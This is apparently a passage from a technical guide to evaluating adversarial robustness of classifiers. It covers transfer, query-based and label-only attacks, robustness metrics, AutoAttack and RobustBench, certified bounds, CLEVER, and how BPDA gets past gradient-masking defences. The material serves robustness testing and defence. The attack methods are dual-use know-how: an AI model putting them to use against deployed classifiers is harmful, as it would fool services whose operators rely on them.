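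Nobody knows the right *c* for a deep network in advance, so ART searches for it. Starting from 0.1, it would try 0.2 and then 0.4, which succeeds, and then narrow down the threshold between those last two values. Each trial is a complete optimisation with many gradient calculations, which makes the attack far slower than FGSM.

The attack keeps each pixel in the permitted range by writing it as a function of a new variable, *w*. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it sets each one to (tanh(*w*) + 1) / 2 and searches over *w*. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays in range whatever *w* is, so the attack never has to clip it. ART's ℓ∞ version uses the same method but sets the limits by the budget as well as the range, so it solves the fixed-budget problem. The original ℓ∞ attack searched for the smallest change, with no guarantee that the result would fit a given budget.

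Many of ART's other attacks use the same techniques for different goals. The Elastic Net attack adapts Carlini and Wagner's method to ℓ1. The Jacobian Saliency Map Attack targets ℓ0 by changing two values at a time until the model predicts the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changed values. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools the model on many images. To build it, the attack goes through a collection of images, runs an ordinary attack such as DeepFool on each one that doesn't yet fool the model, and adds the result to the shared change. An adversarial patch isn't restricted to small changes, because it is meant to work when printed and placed in front of a camera.

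### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker without access to the target model's gradients can train or download a substitute model for the same task, run a white-box attack on it and send the resulting inputs to the target. This often works because different models share some weaknesses. The search requires no queries to the target.

The success rate depends heavily on the pair of models. BlackboxBench's online leaderboard includes results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In one set of results, the simplest repeated version of FGSM, computed on a ResNet-50 network, fooled that network every time but fooled a ResNeXt-29 on 37.9% of images and a PyramidNet on 4.9%. A stronger method, which attacks many variants of the substitute at once, raised the rates for the latter two networks to 98.9% and 64.4%.

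The choice of method made almost no difference against a network trained on adversarial examples, though it had mattered a lot for the ordinary networks. Every method in the same set succeeded on between 4.0% and 5.1% of images. Under another attack setting on the leaderboard, the range was 32% to 34%.

Zheng and colleagues also found extremely low transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained networks on ImageNet. Their analysis suggests that the two kinds of network respond to different levels of detail in an image, so a change that misleads one may have little effect on the other. Transfer was much better between two adversarially trained networks. A tester who attacks a defended model through an ordinary substitute may therefore get a low success rate because the substitute was a poor choice. Examples also transferred easily between ConvNeXt and Swin networks, which process images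 quite differently, so similar architecture is a weaker guide to transfer than one might expect.

More computation doesn't always help, because an attack can fit the substitute model too closely. Several transfer attacks with momentum worked best after 10 steps and got worse with more, apparently because they kept accumulating old gradients.

Some attacks combine several substitute models and use a few queries to the target to decide how much weight to give each one. *TransferBench* tested multi-substitute attacks in 17 settings, including different combinations of models and robust targets. The attacks failed to generalise to the harder settings, and refining them with queries brought little or no benefit. Earlier evaluations had used conditions that favoured the attacks.

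### Searching with scores

A score-based attack sends altered inputs to the target and reads the probability or raw score for each class. Zeroth-Order Optimization (ZOO) uses the scores to estimate the gradient, and then proceeds like Carlini and Wagner's attack. To find out how the output depends on one value, it raises that value slightly, lowers it slightly and compares:

> slope ≈ (output at *x*ᵢ + *h* − output at *x*ᵢ − *h*) / 2*h*

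In the linear example, raising and lowering *x*₁ by *h* = 0.01 gives outputs of 0.72 and 0.68. Dividing the difference, 0.04, by 2*h*, or 0.02, gives the correct weight of 2. Each weight takes two queries, so six queries recover all three. A 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 values, so a full gradient would take 301,056 queries, and the attack needs many gradients. ZOO therefore updates only a small selection of values at a time. Other attacks save queries by testing random directions that change all the values together.

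Square Attack tries random changes instead of estimating gradients, so it also works on models whose gradients are useless. For an ℓ∞ budget, it picks a random square in the image, shifts each colour channel inside the square up or down by the full budget, and queries the model. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead has shrunk and discards it otherwise. Each attempt uses one query, and the squares become smaller as the attack goes on.

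Zheng and colleagues tested score-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with ResNet-50 as the main target. Square Attack reached the highest success rate fastest among the random search methods. Its success rate rose from 31% with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 to 100% with a budget of 32/255. NES, which estimates gradients from random directions, reached 79% at the larger budget.

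Each untargeted attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image. The limit for targeted attacks was 100,000, because most attacks failed to produce even one adversarial example with the lower limit. Against defended networks, targeted score-based attacks took from a few thousand queries to 30,000 or 40,000.

The most successful attacks in these tests combined scores with information from a substitute model. They needed the fewest queries and did well even with small budgets. One of them, MCG, lost only 10% to 15% of its success rate when the target had a defence. *TransferBench*, by contrast, found that queries added almost nothing to transfer. The two benchmarks tested different things, since many of the combined attacks in *BlackboxBench* use the substitute to guide a long search of the target. Still, the disagreement is a reason to be careful with claims that a substitute and a handful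 of queries will be enough.

A limit on queries can make a model look more robust than it is. Zheng and colleagues found that adding random noise to each input mainly increased the number of queries attacks needed and did not greatly reduce their eventual success. A test that stopped early would greatly overestimate the protection this defence gives against an attacker who keeps querying.

The choice of architecture has a similar effect. Attacks generally needed more queries to succeed against newer networks such as ConvNeXt and ViT than against ResNet-50 or VGG-19. When transfer attacks used the target itself as the substitute, which amounts to a white-box attack, the newer networks were no more robust than the older ones.

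### Searching with labels alone

Some services return only the predicted class, which small changes to the input usually don't affect. A decision-based attack therefore starts with an input that the model already assigns to a different class from the original image, such as random noise or a picture of something else, and moves it towards the original while keeping the predicted class different.

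In the linear example, the attacker could begin at (0, 1, 0), which the model puts in class 0. The class changes somewhere on the straight line from there to the original input. Testing the midpoint shows which half contains the change, and ten such queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length. The result is about (0.379, 0.684, 0.253), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.323 from the original. The minimum distance is 0.306, so this starting point happened to lead to a nearly optimal result. On a photograph, the first boundary point is usually far from the best one.

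The Boundary Attack starts from an input the model already misclassifies and uses a random walk to bring it closer to the original. At each step, it tries a small sideways move followed by a small move towards the original, and keeps the result only if the model is still wrong. Each try takes at least one query, and most bring little progress.

HopSkipJump gets more information from the labels by using them to estimate which direction leads away from the correct class. It moves to the boundary by repeated halving, as above, and then queries the model at many points a small random step away. Each label shows which side of the boundary a step landed on. The attack adds up the steps that landed on the wrong-class side and subtracts the others to estimate the direction. It moves that way, returns to the boundary and repeats the process. The *HopSkipJumpAttack* paper reports that this takes significantly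 fewer queries than the Boundary Attack.

The Boundary Attack can need on the order of a million queries to produce a suitably small change to an ImageNet photograph, and HopSkipJump around a hundred thousand. Zheng and colleagues found that the earliest decision-based attacks had low success rates and used many queries, and that methods published after 2020 did much better. In their tests against defences, the random search methods RayS and SFA succeeded more than 70% of the time, and three successors to HopSkipJump around 40%. Two older methods often failed on every image.

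*Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) notes that query attacks generally succeed more often than transfer attacks but need many queries, and that the task is harder when the attacker sees only labels. Thousands of nearly identical requests also cost money and may attract the service operator's attention. A tester who owns the model uses only computing time, and so has little reason to copy an attacker's query limit unless the threat model includes one.

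### Tables: when a small change is impossible

All these attacks treat any input within the budget and the permitted range as one that could occur. This is nearly true for pixels, but in a table of loan applications, many small changes to a row would produce an applicant who could not exist.

Suppose the three inputs of the linear model are the amount an applicant asks for, the applicant's income and the number of past missed payments, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and class 1 means refusal. The minimal ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.2 lowers the amount, raises the income and lowers the number of missed payments. But the applicant can't change the payment history the bank holds. With that input fixed, the minimal perturbation is 0.7 / (2 + 1), or 0.233. If the bank also verifies income, only the amount can change, and the minimal perturbation is 0.35. An attack with a budget of 0.25 would succeed in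 the first two cases and fail in the third.

Some columns can change only in certain ways. The number of missed payments is a whole number, so if the scale runs from 0 to 20 payments, a budget of 0.03 allows a change of at most 0.6 of a payment, which is too small to change the value. A category such as housing status often takes up several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. A sign step of 0.25 could turn "owner" from (1, 0, 0) into (0.75, 0.25, 0.25), which matches no housing status. Switching from owner to tenant changes two columns by 1 each, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 rules it out, even if an applicant could easily tick a different box.

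Columns may also depend on each other. An interest-free loan of 12,000 over 24 months has a monthly instalment of 500. If an attack lowers the amount by 5% to 11,400 but leaves the instalment at 500, the values no longer match, and a simple check would reject the row. A consistent attack also has to lower the instalment to 475, and this may push the model's score in the wrong direction.

The scale of each column also affects the result. If the income column is scaled over a range of 0 to 200,000, a budget of 0.05 allows a change of 10,000. If the developer had extended the range to 1,000,000 to include a few very rich applicants, the same budget would allow a change of 50,000. Both changes are the same size under the norm, although the larger one is much harder to fake.

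A change that is possible in practice may also change the correct answer, in which case it isn't adversarial. For example, a loan applicant who asks for less money may deserve approval, and the model is then right to change its answer. But inventing a higher income doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay, so a model that approves the loan because of it has made a mistake. Testers can assume that a small change to an image leaves its true class the same, but with tabular data they have to judge this for each column.

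Attack software can handle some of these limits. Several of ART's attacks, including PGD and HopSkipJump, accept a mask that marks which features may change. After each step, a tester's own code can round values that must be whole numbers, choose a single category and recalculate columns that depend on others. Testers can also add a penalty for broken rules to the quantity that the attack minimises, much as Carlini and Wagner's method penalises failure to change the class.

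These rules need to be part of the search. If a tester ignores them, impossible rows count as successful attacks and the model looks weaker than it is. If the tester runs an ordinary attack and discards the impossible rows afterwards, the model can look stronger than it is. For example, DeepFool's change to the loan applicant's row alters the missed payments, so the tester would discard it and record that the model had withstood the attack. But changing only the amount and income would have changed the decision with an ℓ2 change of 0.313, barely larger than DeepFool's 0.306.

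## From attack results to a robustness score

For each input, an attack either finds an altered copy that fools the model or fails to find one. To compare two models, a tester has to reduce thousands of these outcomes to one or two numbers, and the choice of metric can change which model scores better.

### Ten inputs and two attacks

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on the same ten images and records the smallest ℓ∞ change each attack used to fool the model. The changes are in units of 1/255, or one grey level.

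| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Attack B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 14 | 22 |
| Smaller of the two | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 14 | 20 |

The model misclassifies the first two of the ten images without any change, so its clean accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. At a budget of 8, the model misclassifies images 1 to 5 under attack A, which leaves a robust accuracy of 50%. Attack B leaves 40%. But a real attacker can use whichever attack works better on each image, which reduces robust accuracy to 30% because the model classifies only images 7, 9 and 10 correctly under both attacks.

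Averaging the results of the two attacks would give 45%, which doesn't match the result any attacker would get. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists this kind of averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

The attack success rate usually covers only the inputs that the model originally classified correctly. At a budget of 8, attack A succeeds on three of the eight correctly classified inputs (37.5%), attack B on four (50%) and the two together on five (62.5%). Robust accuracy is the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of these inputs on which both attacks fail, so 80% × 37.5% again gives 30%. Some papers also count the two images that were wrong from the start as successes, which raises the combined rate to 70%, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

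Attack success rate can also make a poor classifier look robust, because it excludes images that the model already gets wrong. For example, a model with a clean accuracy of 40% and an attack success rate of 25% has a robust accuracy of only 30%.

### Accuracy at every budget

A single budget hides how quickly the model fails as the budget grows. Repeating the count at several budgets gives a curve:

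| Budget | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 80% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Attack B | 80% | 70% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Better attack per input | 80% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The curve of accuracy against perturbation budget starts at the clean accuracy and never rises as the budget grows. Two models' curves can cross. When they do, the better model depends on the budget, so if a paper reports only one budget, that choice determines which model looks better.

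The median minimal perturbation is the budget at which the curve passes 50%. It is 8 for attack A, halfway between the fifth and sixth smallest changes (7 and 9), and 6.5 for attack B. Using the better attack for each input also gives a median of 6.5, even though this combination breaks one more image than attack B at a budget of 8, because the median depends only on the middle of the list. The mean minimal perturbation, which equals the area under the curve, is lower for the combination (7.1) than for attack B (8.0), but a few images that need very large changes can raise it a lot.

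Leaving out the two misclassified images raises the medians to 9.5 for attack A and 7 for the combination. Both conventions appear in the literature.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that the model fails on that input, since anyone can feed it the altered image and check, but a failed attack shows only that one search, with one group of settings, found no such image. On input 8, attack A needed a change of 12, while attack B needed only 7. A tester who ran only attack A would have counted that image as safe at a budget of 8. A third attack might fool the model on input 7 with a change of 8, which would lower the robust accuracy to 20%.

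Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, because further attacks can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The minimal perturbations in the table are also upper bounds, since another attack may find smaller ones. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard for the usual norms, even for a single-layer network, so for large networks an estimate from attacks is usually the only figure available.

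### AutoAttack

An upper bound is only as good as the attack behind it, and testers often choose the settings badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, took most of those choices away. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, maximises the usual cross-entropy loss for 100 steps.
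2. APGD runs again with a different loss, called DLR, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each.
3. FAB searches for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class, again with nine classes and 100 steps for each.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the previous attacks failed to break. An image that no attack breaks has withstood up to 1,900 gradient steps as well as the queries. A weak model fails early, so testing it takes little compute.

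The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) compares the correct class's score with the highest wrong one, and divides by the gap between the largest and the third-largest score:

> DLR = −(*Z*_y − max *Z*ᵢ) / (*Z*₍₁₎ − *Z*₍₃₎)

If the scores are 10 for the correct class and 6 and 2 for two other classes, DLR is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the model's decisions or the DLR. But the cross-entropy loss falls from about 0.02 to zero within the computer's precision, and its gradient vanishes too. The version in AutoAttack replaces the highest wrong score with the target class's score and adjusts the divisor slightly.

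AutoAttack needs no tuning because APGD sets its own step size, and Croce and Hein fixed the few settings of FAB and Square Attack at the same values for every dataset, model and norm. The tester supplies a model, images, a norm and a budget.

The variety of the four attacks matters more than the strength of any one. One model in the AutoAttack paper's tests had a clean accuracy of 93.52% and still had 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of APGD, which is higher than any robust accuracy on today's leaderboard for the same budget. The DLR version reduced the model's accuracy to zero. Across all the deterministic models tested, the DLR version's result was always less than 12 percentage points from the best single attack's. The largest gaps for the other attacks were 89 points for the cross-entropy version, 59 for FAB and 70 for Square Attack.

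The attacks also succeed on different images, as A and B do in the ten-input example. Against a model trained with bilateral adversarial training, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 31.19%, and the four together reduced it to 29.35%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that took 180 restarts of PGD. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but don't claim that it finds every adversarial example.

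A small example in RobustBench's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, compares Foolbox's default attack, PGD, with two attacks from AutoAttack. An adversarially trained network had 58% accuracy on 50 CIFAR-10 images under Foolbox's PGD. Its accuracy fell to 54% under the cross-entropy version of APGD and to 52% when the DLR version was added, which is three more misclassified images than under Foolbox's PGD. The same network scores 59.53% under the full AutoAttack on the whole test set, so the choice of 50 images changed the result more than the choice of attack did.

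### RobustBench's rules and its leaders

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted models under a white-box threat model with fixed budgets. The budget for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) is an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 or an ℓ2 change of 0.5. For ImageNet, it is an ℓ∞ change of 4/255. Submitters must have a public paper and share the trained model so that the organisers can repeat the test.

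The organisers also exclude three kinds of model, because standard attacks often fail on them for reasons other than robustness:

- models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for instance because they round their inputs;
- models that use randomness when they predict, since the gradient changes from one run to the next and even the meaning of "classified correctly" becomes unclear;
- models that solve an optimisation problem for every prediction, since computing gradients through it is very expensive.

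Croce and colleagues concede that this may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable figures for fewer defences to doubtful figures for all. Some doubtful figures still get through. A network called k-Winners-Take-All had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and Square Attack alone, restarted 30 times, reduced it to 7.40%. Square Attack uses only the model's scores, so it shouldn't do much better than attacks with full access to the model. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the gradient attacks' result.

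RobustBench therefore has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy any attack has produced, and it ranks models by the second. The top CIFAR-10 model currently differs between the two columns. The ImageNet figures below come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which lists only AutoAttack results.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
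| CIFAR-10: WideResNet-94-16, adversarially trained | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10: the same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10: WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet: Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | – |

MeanSparse is an addition to a trained network that flattens small variations in its internal features. Measured with AutoAttack, it improves a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 1.57 points. An adaptive attack, which replaces the flattening with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, eliminates that gain. It also eliminates the gain for another CIFAR-10 network and for one on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, whose accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. These drops range from 2.2 to 3.1 points. A similar drop would bring the ImageNet leader from 62.12%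 to 59% or 60%, so its current score may be too high.

In July 2026, Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. The leaderboard also omits some strong results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a large vision transformer that beat the previous ImageNet ℓ∞ record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points. That record was near 59.6%, so the new result would be about 71%, far above anything in Bunzel's list.

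Clean accuracy should be reported alongside robust accuracy because robust training usually lowers it. The CIFAR-10 leader's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network on the same leaderboard, but the best ordinary classifier that Bunzel found reaches 99.50%. On ImageNet, the best ordinary classifier reaches 91.0%, over 12 points above the robust leader. Part of that gap comes from better architectures and more training data. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary models with the same architecture, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, under the ℓ∞ budgets.

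### Proving a lower bound

Showing that a model is safe on an image requires a proof that covers every permitted change, which attacks cannot provide. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. In the ten-input example, a verifier might prove that no change of up to 8 alters the model's classification of inputs 9 and 10 but fail to prove this for input 7. Certified accuracy would then be 20%, compared with an attacked accuracy of 30%. The true value would be 30% if the model is safe on input 7 and 20% if it is not.

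Interval propagation is the simplest proof of this kind. It replaces each input value with the range that the budget allows, then calculates the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, no permitted change can alter the prediction. This takes about as long as two ordinary predictions, because it tracks a lower and an upper limit for each value.

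The bent model from the discussion of PGD shows where the method loses precision. Its score at (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) is 0.7, and the class changes when the score is no longer positive:

> *g*(*x*) = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5*x*₃ − 0.2 + 4 × max(0, *x*₂ − 0.55)

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.22, *x*₂ can lie anywhere from 0.28 to 0.72. Interval propagation takes the lowest value of the linear part, −0.07, which requires *x*₂ = 0.72. It then adds the lowest value of the extra unit, zero, which requires *x*₂ to be at most 0.55. The total is negative, so interval propagation can't prove that the model is safe at this budget. The model is in fact safe, because *x*₂ can't meet both conditions at once and the lowest score any single input can reach is 0.10.

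On this model, interval propagation certifies every budget below 0.2. The true minimal perturbation is 0.26, but PGD with steps of 0.1 failed at 0.27 and succeeded at 0.3. A tester with only these two methods would know that the minimal perturbation lies between 0.2 and 0.3.

An exact verifier closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. Whether the extra unit is off or on, the model is linear and has an exact solution, which is 0.26 in both cases here. But each additional unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases. Practical verifiers discard most cases early with bounds that are quick to compute and split only the rest, but even this becomes infeasible for very large networks.

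The annual VNN-COMP competition measures progress on this problem. The organisers give each team's verifier the same networks and properties to prove, on cloud hardware of equal cost. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the seventh round for July 24 and 25, 2026, in Lisbon. The competition compares verifiers on chosen problems, so a verifier's high ranking doesn't give a certified accuracy for any particular image classifier.

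### The gap on one model

Certificates are much tighter when developers train a network to be easy to verify. RobustBench includes one such network for CIFAR-10, with five layers:

| Measure | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 44.73% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 32.64% |
| Proven accuracy | 32.24% |

The true robust accuracy lies between 32.24% and 32.64%, which leaves only 40 of the 10,000 test images undecided. The tradeoff is that the model misclassifies more than half of all unaltered images. Croce and colleagues warn that certified accuracy often falls far below true robust accuracy for networks trained without certification in mind, so their leaderboard ranks models by their accuracy under attack.

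This network also shows how misleading a success rate can be. Under AutoAttack, the five-layer network classifies 32.64% of all test images correctly, while a well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 classifies 44.04% correctly. The five-layer network still looks far more robust by success rate, because AutoAttack succeeds on only 27% of the images that network classifies correctly before the attack, against 49% for the 2018 network.

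Making a model verifiable barely reduces its accuracy on an easier task. Croce and Hein describe a verifiable model for MNIST's handwritten digits with a clean accuracy of 98.38%. For ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, it has an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack and a proven accuracy of 93.32%. It was also the most attack-resistant MNIST model in their tests.

### Tree ensembles

Decision trees have no useful gradients, but a single tree is still easy to verify. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, such as "income between 0.40 and 0.55 and debt below 0.30", and gives every input in that box the same score. A verifier can find the nearest box with a different class and measure the input's distance to it.

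In an ensemble, the scores of several trees are added together, which brings back the problem with intervals. Suppose an applicant's income is 0.50 and the budget allows any value from 0.40 to 0.60. The first tree gives +0.6 for an income of at least 0.45 and −0.1 below that. The second gives +0.2 for an income below 0.55 and −0.5 otherwise. The total is +0.1 for incomes below 0.45, +0.8 from 0.45 up to 0.55, and +0.1 from 0.55 upward, so the decision stays positive across the whole range. Adding each tree's worst score gives −0.6, which wrongly suggests that the decision could change. No income can produce that total, because it would have to be both below 0.45 and at least 0.55.

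ART's verifier for tree ensembles rules out combinations of leaves that no single input could reach. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs, and two leaves from different trees are compatible if their boxes overlap. The verifier searches for the compatible combination with the worst total score. Because the regions are boxes, a whole combination is possible whenever every pair in it overlaps, so checking pairs is enough. With hundreds of trees there are too many combinations to search, so the method solves small groups of trees and adds up their worst cases. This still gives a valid lower bound, but a looser one. Larger groups tighten the bound but take more computing time.

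### Randomized smoothing

For large image classifiers, randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals at all. It builds a new classifier from an existing one, *f*, by adding random noise to the image many times and taking the most common answer:

> *g*(*x*) = the class *c* with the highest probability that *f*(*x* + η) = *c*

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. A small change to the image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can barely shift the vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. If the winning class has a probability of at least *p*_A and every other class at most *p*_B, the prediction stays the same for any ℓ2 change smaller than

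> *R* = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. More noise increases the radius for a given vote but makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers *p*_A and the clean accuracy.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the evaluator estimates them from samples and accepts a small chance of error. Suppose that chance is 0.1% and all of 1,000 noisy copies of an image get the same class. The evaluator can then conclude only that *p*_A is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 with σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies get the same class, the radius grows to 1.91. This increase of about 55% takes a hundred times as much computation for every image.

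Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet in 2019 for ℓ2 changes below 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet. The 49% isn't comparable with the 62.12% under AutoAttack in the leaderboard table, mainly because the budgets differ. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 produces an ℓ2 change of about 6.1, roughly twelve times the certified limit. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network deployed without the noise and voting.

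An attacker can also use the certificate. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an altered image by the radius around it within which the smoothed classifier provably keeps giving the wrong class.

### ART's summary metrics

ART offers several metrics that summarize a model's robustness in one number, without a curve or a proof. Two are older and simple.

Empirical robustness, as Nicolae and colleagues define it, is the average size of the change in successful attacks, divided by the size of the original input. Leaving out failed attacks is a serious flaw. Suppose the ten images have equal norms, and attack A has a budget of 8. It succeeds on three correctly classified images with changes of 3, 5 and 7, an average of 5. Without a budget, it succeeds on all eight correctly classified images, with an average change of about 10. The same model appears twice as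 robust because the attack was allowed to make larger changes. If a model withstands every attack, there are no successful changes to average.

Loss sensitivity is the average length of the loss gradient at the test inputs. A lower value is supposed to indicate a smoother, more robust model, but the gradient is measured only at the unperturbed inputs, and its length depends on the model's confidence. Multiplying the raw scores by 100, as in the DLR example, would reduce loss sensitivity almost to zero on confidently classified images without making the model more robust.

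*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that doesn't depend on any attack and takes into account the model's slope around the input as well as at it. The score is based on a valid bound. If the correct class leads by a margin *m*, and this lead can shrink by at most *L* per unit of change anywhere near the input, then no change smaller than *m*/*L* can alter the class. In the bent model, *m* is 0.7 and the steepest slope for an ℓ∞ change is 5.5, which occurs when the extra unit is on, so every change below 0.127 is safe. The smallest change that actually alters the class is 0.26, about twice as large.

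Nobody knows *L* for a deep network, so CLEVER estimates it. It samples batches of random points around the input, computes the gradient of the lead at each point and keeps the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits these slopes to a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, and uses the distribution's upper limit as its estimate of *L*. In the original tests, on networks including ResNet and Inception-v3, the scores agreed with the size of the changes that strong attacks needed.

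A certificate needs an *L* at least as large as the steepest slope, which sampling can't guarantee. If the samples miss a small steep region, the estimate of *L* is too low and the supposedly safe distance is too large. Goodfellow (2018) raised this objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*.

Rounding the inputs is enough to make CLEVER overestimate the safe distance. Suppose the linear model without the extra unit first rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. Its output then consists of flat steps, so the gradient is zero at practically every point that CLEVER samples. The estimated *L* is therefore zero, and the estimated safe distance is as large as the region sampled. But moving each of the three inputs by 0.26 changes the class.

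Weng, Zhang and colleagues (*On Extensions of CLEVER*, 2018) responded by replacing steps such as rounding with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients, and tested this on a 121-layer network for ImageNet. The repair works for input transformations that the tester knows about and can approximate. The CLEVER score is still an estimate from samples, so a high score can't replace a certificate.

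GREAT Score rates a model as a whole. The tester uses a generative model to produce images of known classes, then runs the classifier on them. The score rises with how much more confident the classifier is in the correct class than in any other, averaged over the images. It requires only predictions, not gradients or attacks, so it works on services that don't give access to their models. *GREAT Score* (2023) applies it to online face recognition. The score's ranking of models agreed closely with RobustBench's and took a small fraction of the computation.

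The theory behind GREAT Score covers only ℓ2 changes and the average over the images that the generator produces. A model can have a high average even if some images are very easy to attack, and if the generator rarely produces unusual images, the score will barely reflect the model's robustness on them. The score also depends on the model's confidence, so two models that make identical decisions can receive different scores. It is better suited to comparing many models quickly than to deciding whether one of them can withstand an attacker.

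## Why a robustness score can be too high

An attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy because it can miss adversarial examples, for a few images or for nearly all of them. The largest overestimates usually come from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients don't help the attack find adversarial examples that exist. The attack fails and the score rises, but an attacker who finds those examples another way can still fool the model.

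Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced masking in published defences to three sources: steps without a usable gradient, randomness, and computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They worked out how an attacker can get around each one. An adaptive attack is an attack designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works.

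### Steps without a usable gradient

Rounding, which also caused CLEVER to give a wrong score, is the simplest case. Suppose the developer of the linear model from the earlier examples, *f*(*x*) = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5*x*₃ − 0.2, adds a defence that rounds every input to the nearest 0.1. At (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), the score is 0.7. Rounding removes small changes to the input, so the gradient is zero. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero. It can run for a thousand steps without changing the input, and the tester then records that the model withstood the attack.

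The attacker's answer is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the model with the rounding to get the score, but puts a smooth stand-in in place of the rounding when it computes the gradient. Rounding barely changes the input, so the stand-in can simply return the input as it is. The gradient is then (2, −1, 0.5), as it was before the developer added the defence. With a budget of 0.26 and steps of 0.13, PGD now succeeds:

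| Step | Input | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.50, 0.40) | (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.70 |
| 1 | (0.47, 0.63, 0.27) | (0.5, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.35 |
| 2 | (0.34, 0.76, 0.14) | (0.3, 0.8, 0.1) | −0.35 |

A black-box attack can also succeed if it tests large enough changes to the input. Raising and lowering *x*₁ by 0.01 gives the same score, but doing so by 0.1 gives scores of 0.9 and 0.5. Dividing the 0.4 difference in score by the 0.2 difference in *x*₁ gives the correct weight of 2.

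Athalye and colleagues found that the attack must use the real step when it computes the score. Using the stand-in there too made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong.

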